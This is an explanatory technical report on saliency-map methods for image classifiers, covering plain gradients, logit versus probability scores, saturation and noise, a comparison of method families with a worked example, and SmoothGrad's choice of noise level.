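# Saliency maps beyond the plain gradient: averaging, perturbation, local approximation and extremal masks

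## Computing and displaying the plain gradient map

A saliency map shows which parts of an input, usually an image, a neural network's output depends on. It scores every pixel or region by its importance to that output and displays the scores as brightness or colour. People want such maps because high accuracy on a test set does not show which parts of the images a network relies on. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, mention a cancer classifier with high test accuracy that based its decisions on rulers, which appeared in the photographs where a dermatologist already suspected cancer. A saliency map that was brightest on the ruler would reveal this.

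The simplest saliency map for a deep network is the gradient map, which shows the derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels. It takes little compute but looks noisy, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes it that way. Later methods try to improve on it by averaging many gradients, altering the image and measuring the output, or approximating the network near the image with a simple model.

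### The classifier and its scores

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one number per class. The image enters as an array of pixel values, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The last layer of the network produces an unbounded number z_c for each class c, called a logit, and a final operation called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

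The score, f(x), is the single number that a map explains. It can be a logit or a probability. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, for example, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The choice between logit and probability affects the map. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the score as the logit, which is the common convention.

Most experiments on saliency maps use a small stock of networks and image sets:

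- VGG16 is a plain stack of 16 layers, most of them convolutional (they slide small filters across the image), with max-pooling in between, an operation that keeps only the largest value in each small window.
- GoogLeNet, also known as Inception, has 22 layers and sorts images of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 classes. Inception v3 is a later version.
- ResNet-50 has 50 layers and shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output.
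- Vision transformers cut the image into patches and pass information between all the patches by self-attention. The original design adds one extra "class token", and the final layer computes the class from it.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images.
- PASCAL VOC has 20 classes of object.
- COCO has 80 classes of object, and one image may contain many objects.

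The figures for the image sets come from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). The type of network matters throughout this report. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saliency methods, including the plain gradient, on eight networks and found that rankings of the methods on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers.

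### From one score to one number per pixel

The gradient of the score is the list of its derivatives with respect to every input value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, one for each channel of each pixel. Each derivative measures the score's sensitivity to one value, which is how fast the score rises when that value increases very slightly and the others stay fixed. Estimating the derivatives by nudging the values one at a time would take 150,528 extra runs of the network. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in ordinary training, computes them all in one backward pass by applying the chain rule from the output to the input.

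Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made a map out of this in four steps:

1. Choose a class and take its logit as the score.
2. Run the image forward through the network, then run one backward pass from the score to the pixels.
3. At each pixel, keep the largest of the three channel derivatives in absolute value.
4. Show the result as a grey-scale picture, brighter where the value is larger.

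For their published pictures they computed ten maps, on cropped and mirrored versions of each image, and averaged them.

The maps roughly locate objects. Simonyan and his co-authors used the brightest 5% of pixels to seed a colour-based segmentation program, drew a box around the result, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network was trained only on class labels, with no example boxes, so this result is decent evidence that large derivatives tend to fall on or near the object.

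### Logit or probability

Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit to the probability, which can rise simply because the other classes' logits fall. They made this argument for a related task, synthesising an image that maximises a class's score, where optimising the probability gave poor pictures. They then used the logit for their maps too.

The difference between the two choices is easy to write down. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative of a probability with respect to an input x. Rearranged, their formula reads:

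∂p_c/∂x = p_c (1 − p_c) × [∂z_c/∂x − weighted average of ∂z_i/∂x over the other classes]

where the weight of each other class is its share of the remaining probability. The factor in front shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes confident: at p_c = 0.99 it is about 0.01. It is the same for every pixel, though, so it disappears once the display rescales the map (it does spoil comparisons of magnitude between images). The bracket is what changes the picture. A patch of fur that raises "dog" and "cat" equally is bright in the logit map for "dog" and, if "cat" is the only serious rival, nearly dark in the probability map. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) has a similar formula for Grad-CAM, a coarser map computed from a late layer of the network, and warns that logit maps can light up regions that belong to other classes.

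Lerma and Lucas also raise a more awkward objection to the logit, which is that its gradient can change while the probabilities stay the same. Adding 10 to all three logits in the example above leaves the probabilities at 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The added amount can also depend on the image, for example on the brightness of one corner. The probabilities are still the same for every image, but the corner can now dominate the gradient of every logit. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) reports testing this on a real classifier. After such an alteration, the logit-based Grad-CAM heatmaps for a soccer ball were badly distorted, while the probability-based ones did not change. The alteration was made deliberately, and it is unclear how much ordinary training produces anything like it. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does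 not prevent such a shift.

Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities over logits in most cases, except for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. The experimental evidence does not settle the question. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), the results of gradient-based methods differed noticeably between the two scores, and logits gave better localisation. Anyone who publishes a gradient map should therefore state which score it explains.

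### Display choices

The raw gradient has three signed numbers per pixel, some of them very large, and there are different ways to turn them into an image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that the choice greatly affects the impression a map makes.

One must also decide how to merge the colour channels. Simonyan and colleagues took the maximum absolute value, while Sundararajan, Taly and Yan summed the absolute values in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016). A pixel with channel derivatives of 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1 gets 0.3 under the first rule and 0.7 under the second. Summing the signed values gives only 0.1, because 0.3 and −0.3 cancel, and the pixel barely shows.

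Whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the images. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel raises the score, and a negative one means that darkening it does. The sign is informative on MNIST, where the handwritten digits are always white on black. On ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background gives negative derivatives and a bright ball on a dark background gives positive ones, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. A negative value therefore does not mean "evidence against the class", although a red-and-blue colour scheme can make it look that way.

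A few pixels usually have derivatives far larger than the rest. If the display sets the largest value to white, and that value is a hundred times the typical one, the typical pixel appears at 1% brightness and the map looks black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. In a 224 by 224 image, this makes the top 500 or so pixels equally white and spreads the remaining brightness range over the others. Faint structure and noise both become visible, and the differences among the most sensitive pixels are lost.

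Some authors also multiply each derivative by the pixel's own value. The product tends to look sharper, but part of the sharpness can come from the photograph itself, because a black-and-white edge in the image leaves an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. Multiplying also hides every pixel whose value is zero. If black is encoded as 0, the product will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball. Which colour disappears depends on the preprocessing. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the standard practice is to subtract the average of the training images first, which makes zero roughly mid-grey. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) state more generally, in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, that multiplying by the input implicitly compares the image with an all-zero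 reference image.

### When sensitivity is not importance

There is still a good reason to multiply the gradient by the input, as a linear classifier shows. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, where each pixel has a fixed weight, so its gradient is w. Simonyan and colleagues used this case to motivate their method, since the size of a weight seems a natural measure of a pixel's importance. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) uses the same case as a counterexample. Because w does not depend on x, the gradient map is identical for every image, including a blank one, so it cannot show what matters in any particular image.

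A pixel can have a large gradient without contributing to the score. For example, let f = 3x₁ + x₂ and let the image be x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. The whole score of 1 comes from the second pixel, yet the gradient is (3, 1) and ranks the first pixel higher. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives (0, 1), which divides the score correctly if black counts as "nothing there". The gradient correctly measures how much a change to each pixel would affect the score, but most people looking at a saliency map want to know which pixels produced the present score. Fong and Vedaldi think that non-linearity reduces this problem in deep networks without removing it, and that the problem may explain why gradient maps respond strongly in places with no obvious evidence.

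In non-linear networks, the gradient can also fail because of saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-input example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although the input has produced the entire output. Multiplying the derivative by the input still gives zero. Shrikumar and colleagues give a two-input version whose output saturates once the inputs sum to 1. When both inputs equal 1, the gradient is zero for each, and setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Methods that cover one part of an image at a time therefore have the same problem.

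Saturation is common in practice. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random ImageNet images, scaled the brightness of each from zero up to its normal level, and recorded GoogLeNet's probability for the top class. The curve flattened for every image, and for most of them by 20% of normal brightness. The logits flattened too, so the softmax alone does not explain the flattening. They traced the gradients for one image and found that the derivatives were large and fell on the object in the dim versions, but were almost zero at full brightness. The display stretches whatever is left to the full range from black to white, so a map of tiny residual adjustments looks as strong as a map of the main evidence. One remedy is to add up the gradients from black to full brightness.

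### Two readings of the noise

Even where the gradient is not close to zero, a typical map shows scattered bright specks, many of them on the background. Backpropagation computes the derivatives exactly, so the specks are not calculation errors. Smilkov and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The network may really base its decision on pixels scattered across the image, or the derivative may fluctuate so sharply between almost identical images that its value for any single image means little.

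Carter and colleagues provide the best evidence that networks can use scattered pixels. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and removed pixels step by step, each time choosing those whose removal least reduced the classifier's confidence. When only 5% of the pixels remained, networks trained on whole images classified what was left as accurately as the full images and with slightly higher confidence, although it looked meaningless to people. The networks did far worse on random sets of pixels of the same size. Because the pixels were found by a removal search, the experiment does not show that the specks in a gradient map are the same pixels, but it does mean that we cannot dismiss a map merely because it looks meaningless.

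Sundararajan and colleagues, in the 2016 paper, tested the gradient map directly on one photograph, which GoogLeNet labeled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the map's bright pixels lay above and to the left of the camera. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose to 0.9966, and most of the bright pixels in the new gradient map were still outside the camera. They concluded that the gradient was failing to measure importance, and they saw similar misplaced highlights in other images. The two-input example suggests some caution, since removing evidence that duplicates other evidence can also leave the score unchanged. Still, a map that stays bright around the camera after the surroundings have been blacked out is hard to read as a list of what the network relied on.

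The case for meaningless fluctuation is stronger, I think it is fair to say of this literature, than it was in 2017.

Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives of the score with respect to a single pixel while adding noise too faint for a person to see. The network's answer stayed correct, but the derivatives changed a great deal. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) gives a general reason for this. Differentiation multiplies the height of each ripple in a function by its frequency. A ripple with a hundredth of the main trend's height and a hundred times its frequency barely affects the score, but it contributes as much to the derivative as the trend does.

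Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced part of the speckle to the architecture. In the backward pass, max-pooling sends the derivative only to the position that had the largest value in its window, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling in ResNet-50 reduced the fine-grained noise. An untrained ResNet-50 had much the same noise as a trained one, which suggests that not all the specks mark learned evidence. Muzellec and colleagues also filtered the fine detail out of the gradient and found that the filtered gradient predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well.

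Pooling cannot be the only source of trouble, since they report consistent results for a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling layers. *DAVE* (2026) identifies another in transformers. Self-attention in effect multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. In one dimension that is a(x)·x, with derivative a(x) + a′(x)·x. The first term is the weight the network applied, and the second measures how the weight would shift if the input changed. A plain gradient map adds the two, while the method in *DAVE* discards the second term before averaging.

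## Choosing a method by the question it answers

Researchers have proposed dozens of alternatives to the plain gradient map and usually sort them by how they are computed. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) group them into three families, based on backpropagation, perturbation and approximation. This grouping is a good introduction to the field, but it doesn't help much with choosing a method, because two methods from the same family can measure quite different things.

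### The three families

Backpropagation-based methods carry information from the output back towards the pixels. The plain gradient is the simplest. DeConvNet and Guided Backprop discard negative values on the way back. CAM and Grad-CAM combine gradients, weights or activations at one layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Excitation Backprop replace the derivative with other rules for passing importance from layer to layer. Fong and colleagues favor these methods for needing little computation, since one forward and one backward pass are enough. They criticize some of them for producing the same map regardless of which output is being explained, or even of the network's weights.

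Perturbation-based methods change the image and measure how the score changes. Occlusion covers the image with a patch at one position after another, and RISE covers it with many random patterns. Fong and Vedaldi's 2017 method searches for a mask, an array of values from 0 to 1 that sets how much of each pixel to keep. A later method trains a second network to predict such a mask directly. The resulting maps have a clear meaning because they show the effect of a definite change. But nobody can try every possible change, so someone has to choose representative ones. An unrestricted search also tends to find patterns that exploit quirks of the network. Fong and colleagues don't state how much computation these methods need. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) mention running times of up to hours for a single image in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for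 Deep Neural Networks*.

Approximation-based methods replace the network near the image with a simpler model that people can interpret. LIME, for example, fits a linear model. Fong and colleagues also put the plain gradient in this group, since it gives the slope of the network's linear approximation at the image. They mention decision trees too, but consider them less suited to images. They list no drawbacks for approximation-based methods.

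### What the survey gets wrong

The survey groups SmoothGrad with DeConvNet and Guided Backprop as methods that reduce noise by adjusting the backpropagation rules of certain layers. This is a mistake, because SmoothGrad doesn't change those rules. Smilkov and colleagues, who discuss the rule-changing methods separately, add random noise to the image, run ordinary backpropagation on each noisy copy and average the results. They saw little visible change beyond 50 copies, so a map takes about 50 passes instead of one. The mistake also gives readers an unfair reason to distrust SmoothGrad. In the published tests that Sarpong and Commey collect, randomising the network's weights barely changes maps from DeConvNet and Guided Backprop, but it does change SmoothGrad maps.

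Two well-known methods are missing, although both appeared in 2017. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a baseline, which is an input that stands for "no information" (often a black image), and the actual image. Sundararajan and colleagues say it takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, so it does not fit the single-pass description either. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature its average effect on the score over all possible orders of adding the features. Both methods divide the score among the features, an aim that Fong and colleagues do not discuss.

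The double listing of the plain gradient is not a slip, but it does show how much the families overlap. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight methods from all three families amount to fitting a linear model to the network. The methods differ in the altered inputs on which the model has to fit, and in what counts as an error:

- Matching the network's slopes on noisy copies of the input gives SmoothGrad, and shrinking the noise to nothing gives the plain gradient.
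- Matching slopes on copies scaled down towards zero gives Integrated Gradients.
- Matching scores on copies with parts removed gives LIME, occlusion or KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHAP values), depending on which parts one removes and how one weights the copies.

Guided Backprop, DeConvNet and Grad-CAM do not fit this scheme. Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits one set of altered inputs, its worst error on some other set is at least as large as the worst error of the best single linear model for the whole input space. That error is large when the function is strongly curved. The best method therefore depends on which changes to the input matter.

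Sarpong and Commey's 2026 taxonomy has four families: Shapley values, path methods, gradients and backpropagation, and perturbation. It fills the gaps by including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and it moves LIME to the perturbation family. It also correctly treats SmoothGrad as repeated ordinary passes. Its list of five choices that a method can involve is more useful than the families: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing credit between layers. For example, the choice of baseline changes the Integrated Gradients result for f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives each feature ½, while (1, 0) gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second has changed. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the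 model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

Their taxonomy is also slightly inconsistent. They write that perturbation methods need no backpropagation, but they count optimised masks as perturbation methods, and Fong and colleagues use gradients to find those masks.

### Four questions

Someone who asks which pixels matter may have any of four questions in mind:

1. Sensitivity: how much does the score change if this pixel changes very slightly?
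2. Share: how much of the score, compared with the baseline's, comes from this pixel?
3. Sufficiency: which small region keeps the score high when the network sees only that region? The search for it is called preservation.
4. Necessity: which small region, once removed, brings the score down? The search for it is called deletion.

The first two differ in the earlier example of f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (0, 1), where the score is more sensitive to x₁ but comes entirely from x₂. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and shares "global" ones. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts this distinction and recommends comparing the two kinds separately.

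Papers use the word "sensitivity" in different senses. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), it means the effect of removing the top-ranked features, which belongs under necessity. Sundararajan and colleagues use it for a rule about the shares assigned to features, which the plain gradient breaks.

For the last two questions, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives exact definitions. Let f(S) be the average score when the features in a set S keep their values and random reference values replace the rest. S is sufficient, within a tolerance ε, if f(S) is within ε of the original score. S is necessary if replacing its features, and keeping the rest, gives a score within ε of the score with every feature replaced. This is stricter than the everyday meaning of "necessary", because replacing S has to eliminate the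 evidence, not just weaken it.

Fong and colleagues define the two searches using a mask m, where m⊗x is the image with only the region selected by m left intact. For a region of a given area, preservation maximises f(m⊗x) and deletion minimises f((1−m)⊗x). A hybrid search maximises f(m⊗x) − f((1−m)⊗x).

### A worked example

Three features are enough to make the methods disagree. Let

f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.5·x₃

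at the point (1, 1, 0.4), where removing a feature means setting it to 0. The score is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The first two features are redundant: x₁ and x₂ could be the two headlights of a car, where either one is enough to convince the network, and x₃ a weaker, separate clue.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient averaged over Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
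| Gradient averaged along the path from zero, times the feature's value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Drop in score after removing one feature | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Linear fit over all eight masks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Best two features to preserve | either this | or this | yes |
| Best two features to delete | yes | yes | no |

**Gradient.** The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2, far above the cap of 1, so a small change to either feature doesn't change the output. This is the saturation problem again, caused here by redundancy.

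With independent noise on each feature, the sum x₁ + x₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.71. It falls below 1 in about 8% of the noisy copies, and x₁ and x₂ have a slope of 1 only in those copies. Doubling the noise raises their average slopes from 0.08 to 0.24, so the result depends heavily on the noise level.

**Path.** As all three features grow together from zero, the sum reaches the cap halfway. The slope for x₁ and x₂ is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so it averages 0.5. The three values add up to the score of 1.2.

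**Removing one feature.** If either x₁ or x₂ is removed, the other still reaches the cap alone, so the score doesn't drop. Removing each of the three features in turn gives drops that add up to only 0.2. A map of these drops would make x₁ and x₂ look irrelevant, although together they produce five sixths of the score.

**Linear fit.** Keeping or removing each of three features gives eight masks. The average score is 1.1 over the four masks that keep x₁ and 0.6 over the four that remove it, so a linear fit that weights all eight equally gives x₁ a weight of 0.5. Adding x₁ raises the score by 1 if x₂ is missing and by 0 if x₂ is present, so this weight is an average that matches neither case. The fitted model also overestimates the score for the full input, predicting 1.45 when the true score is 1.2.

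The path average and the linear fit agree here because the function and the point are symmetric in x₁ and x₂, but they can differ elsewhere. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, while averaging over feature orders, as SHAP does, assigns half to each feature. They consider the choice between the two somewhat subjective.

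**Preservation and deletion.** Preservation keeps x₃ and one of the redundant pair, which retains the full 1.2. Keeping both x₁ and x₂ retains only 1.0, because the duplicate takes the place of x₃. Deletion removes both x₁ and x₂, which leaves 0.2, whereas removing x₃ and one of the pair leaves 1.0. The hybrid search also picks x₁ and x₂, because their difference is 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the other pairs.

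The best region to delete can also change completely with its size. The best single feature to delete is x₃, but the best pair does not include x₃. No single ranking of the features can produce both choices, so adding pixels to the best small mask does not always give the best large one.

### What one number per feature leaves out

The example shows that a map's values cannot always predict the effect of removing a set of features. Removing x₁ alone changes nothing, so its value would have to be 0, and so would the value of x₂. But removing both lowers the score by 1, so the two values would have to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion, Integrated Gradients and three related methods can predict the effect of every removal only where the model behaves linearly.

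They also found a slight sign of this in a real network that classifies handwritten digits. They removed pixels from an image of a zero one at a time, in the order that each map ranked them. At first, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest lowered the score faster, but after about 20 pixels, removing those from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. Integrated Gradients had highlighted the empty space in the middle of the zero. They suggest this is because no single pixel there matters much, but many together do.

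Shares also don't show whether one feature is enough or both are needed. In the example, x₁ and x₂ get 0.5 each, and either is enough. They also get 0.5 each in the product x₁·x₂ from the baseline (0, 0), where both are needed. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with a toy program that rates film reviews. The program returns 0.7 if a review contains "nice", and otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good". For a review with both words, the SHAP-style shares are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", which suggests that the words work together, although the smallest sufficient set is "nice" alone.

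Minimal sufficient sets can also leave out features that a model used. For example, another of Camburu and colleagues' programs adds up the opinions in a beer review. If the review praises the smell and criticises the taste equally strongly, the two opinions cancel, and a minimal sufficient set includes neither.

There can also be several sufficient sets. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes the smallest sufficient set from a subset-minimal one, which is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed. A common way to find a subset-minimal set is to remove each feature in turn and put it back if the remaining features no longer suffice. In the example, trying x₁ first leaves x₂ and x₃, while trying x₂ first leaves x₁ and x₃. A reader who sees only one of these sets might wrongly conclude that the network ignored the other headlight.

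It helps to run both preservation and deletion, because a sufficient set can be far from necessary. The set {x₁, x₃} is sufficient, for example, but x₂ alone still scores 1.0. Suppose the sufficient region stays sufficient when more of the image is added to it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* proves that the sufficient and necessary regions must then share features, provided the tolerance is less than half the gap between the image's score and the baseline's. If they shared none, removing the necessary region would leave the sufficient one in place, and the score would have to be both high and close to the baseline's. So if the two searches return regions that don't overlap, either one of the searches failed or adding more of the image to the sufficient region lowered the score.

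### Matching the method to the question

The question a method answers also determines which tests it does well on. Han and colleagues explained predictions on two tabular datasets, one on life expectancy and one on home-equity loans. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar results, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients formed a separate cluster. This second cluster did best when the test set features to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added Gaussian noise. The networks were small, with 20 to 24 input features, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the gap is for images, but the reason for the gap applies there too.

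For continuous inputs such as pixels, Han and colleagues recommend methods like SmoothGrad because they recover the weights of a linear model. That criterion already favours methods that measure sensitivity. A method that measures shares returns each weight times the feature's value, which is correct if shares are what you want. Ancona and colleagues think that people who want an explanation usually do want shares. For the ruler in the skin-cancer photographs, we want to know whether the classifier still predicts cancer when given only the ruler, and whether it stops when the ruler is removed, which neither sensitivity nor shares quite measures.

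If an online service returns only a model's outputs, methods that need gradients won't work. Among perturbation methods, this rules out mask optimisation but not occlusion or RISE, which need only outputs. In the table below, a call is one forward pass, plus a backward pass if the method uses gradients.

| Question | Method | Access | Rough number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at this exact image | Plain gradient | Gradients | 1 |
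| Sensitivity averaged over similar images | SmoothGrad | Gradients | 50 |
| Share of the score relative to a baseline | Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 |
| Share, averaged over all orders of adding regions | SHAP | Outputs only | About a million for 20 regions if exact; fewer with sampling |
| Average effect of a region when other parts are missing too | LIME or RISE | Outputs only | One per random mask, usually hundreds or thousands |
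| Necessity of one region while the rest stays | Occlusion | Outputs only | One per position, so about 200 for a 14 by 14 grid |
| Sufficiency of a region of given area | Extremal perturbation, preservation | Gradients | 1,600 per area, or 9,600 for the six areas that Fong and colleagues use |
| Necessity of a region of given area | Extremal perturbation, deletion | Gradients | The same |
| Both at once | Extremal perturbation, hybrid | Gradients | Twice as many |

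## Averaging gradients over noise or along a path

The plain gradient measures the slope of the score at a single image. That slope may differ sharply from the slope at an image that looks identical, and it may be close to zero because the score has levelled off. Averaging gradients over many images helps with both problems. SmoothGrad averages over copies of the original image with random noise added, which mainly reduces the fluctuation. Integrated Gradients averages along a path from a baseline to the original image, which mainly deals with the levelling off.

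### How SmoothGrad works

For an image x and n noisy copies, the SmoothGrad map is

M(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)]

where ∇f is the gradient of the score and each ε is an array of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The steps are:

1. Add fresh noise to every value of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the score at the noisy copy and keep its signs.
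3. Repeat this n times and average the gradients.
4. Merge the colour channels and take absolute values for display.

The original argument for averaging rests on the single-pixel experiment mentioned earlier, in which the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01. Smilkov and colleagues plotted the pixel's derivatives as fractions of the largest derivative in the whole image, and the swings were large on that scale. They concluded that a local average of the derivatives is more meaningful than their value at any one point.

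They recommend much stronger noise for making maps than in that experiment, though. They compared noise levels on five ImageNet photographs of gazelles, using Inception v3 and 50 copies per map, and preferred a σ of 10 to 20% of the pixel range. On a scale of 0 to 255, this is a standard deviation of about 25 to 51, which is clearly visible as grain. The best level varied from image to image.

The SmoothGrad paper compared maps by eye. Across 200 random images, SmoothGrad maps looked more coherent than plain gradient or Integrated Gradients maps. Guided Backprop gave the sharpest maps but often failed on plain backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. For images containing two recognisable objects, the paper also subtracted one class's map from the other's, and SmoothGrad seemed to separate the objects best. These comparisons are reasonable evidence that SmoothGrad maps are easier to read,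 but weak evidence that they are more accurate, because "coherent" meant that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. If a model relied on the ruler in a skin-cancer photograph, a map that correctly highlighted the ruler would do badly by that standard.

Adding noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner, both for Inception and for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Combining this with averaging over noise gave the cleanest maps. But training with noise produces a different network, whose maps don't explain the original one, so it's an option only for someone who hasn't trained the model yet.

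### The function that the map explains

SmoothGrad has an exact interpretation. Define a blurred version of the score,

f_σ(x) = average of f(x + ε) over the noise.

Averaging and differentiating can be done in either order, so the gradient of f_σ at x equals the average of ∇f(x + ε), which is what SmoothGrad estimates. This holds even for a ReLU network, which has kinks, because its output is continuous and a noisy input has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, derive the result from the theory of convolution and prove that the estimate is unbiased and converges as the number of noisy copies grows. They also show that non-Gaussian noise gives the gradient of a differently blurred function.

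With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad is an accurate gradient map of f_σ, and its values are also the slopes of the best linear fit to f on those copies. How much we can learn about f from it depends on what the blurring removed.

A function of one variable makes this concrete. Let

f(x) = x + 0.1·sin(100x).

This is a straight line of slope 1 with a small ripple on it. The ripple moves the score by at most 0.1, but the slope is 1 + 10·cos(100x), which swings between −9 and 11. Gaussian noise multiplies the ripple's part of the slope by exp(−(100σ)²/2), so the expected SmoothGrad value stays within these limits:

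| Noise σ | Lowest slope | Highest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | −9 | 11 |
| 0.01 | −5.07 | 7.07 |
| 0.02 | −0.35 | 2.35 |
| 0.03 | 0.89 | 1.11 |

At σ = 0.03 the ripple has almost disappeared, and the map shows the underlying slope of 1 nearly everywhere.

These are expected values, which an actual average only approaches. The slopes at individual noisy copies have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average over 50 copies has a standard error of about 1, as large as the slope being estimated. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so going from 50 copies to 100 reduces it by only 30%, which is easy to miss in a picture. The lack of visible change beyond 50 copies, mentioned earlier, is therefore poor evidence that the values have converged.

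The example also shows why absolute values should be taken after averaging. At σ = 0.03, the average of the slopes is about 1, but the average of their absolute values is about 6.4. Taking absolute values first gives a smoother picture, but most of the ripple remains.

### When the ripple is noise and when it is behaviour

The ripple is a real property of f, and whether to remove it depends on the size of the changes in x that matter. Moving x from 0 to 0.01 raises the score by 0.094. The plain gradient at 0 is 11 and predicts a rise of 0.11, while the smoothed slope of 1.11 predicts only 0.011. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.95. For this larger change, the smoothed slope's prediction of 1.11 is roughly right, while the plain gradient's prediction of 11 is more than ten times too large.

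Adversarial examples are images altered imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies them. Researchers who study them care about tiny changes to the image, so removing the ripple would hide the weakness that an attacker exploits. The ripple is mostly a distraction for someone who wants to know whether a network relies on a dog's ears, because that question is about a large change.

Some of the scatter in a saliency map can still be relevant. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. A method that in effect explains a smoother substitute for the network then leaves what they call an "explanation gap" between the substitute and the network.

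Retraining the network is another way to tell accidental features of a map from lasting ones. In *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared their maps for the same test image. The SmoothGrad maps agreed much more closely than the plain gradient maps, which suggests that much of the fine structure depends on which training images the network saw. That structure still reflects how the particular network behaves, so Ye and Farnia distinguish two uses. A developer investigating one misclassification needs to see that network's quirks and should smooth little. More smoothing suits a researcher who wants to learn where anaemia shows up in photographs of the retina, because the map should stay similar if the network is retrained.

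They also prove bounds for both sides of the trade-off. As σ increases, the bound on the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient grows in proportion, while the bound on the map's sensitivity to a change of one training image shrinks towards zero. I don't think the second result is purely a benefit, because heavy blurring flattens any score that stays within fixed limits. All the score's derivatives then become small, so the map is nearly blank for every network and changes little when a training image changes.

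### Choosing the noise level

Too little noise leaves the specks in the map, while too much makes the copies unrecognisable to the network, so that the map averages slopes at images unlike anything in its training. Between these extremes, the noise level determines which features of the score the map shows. A ripple of height a and frequency k contributes at most a·k·exp(−k²σ²/2) to the expected slope. The factor k comes from differentiation and gives more weight to fast ripples, while the exponential comes from the noise and suppresses them, so the product is largest at k = 1/σ. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe this as a band-pass filter, comparing it to a radio tuned to one band of frequencies.

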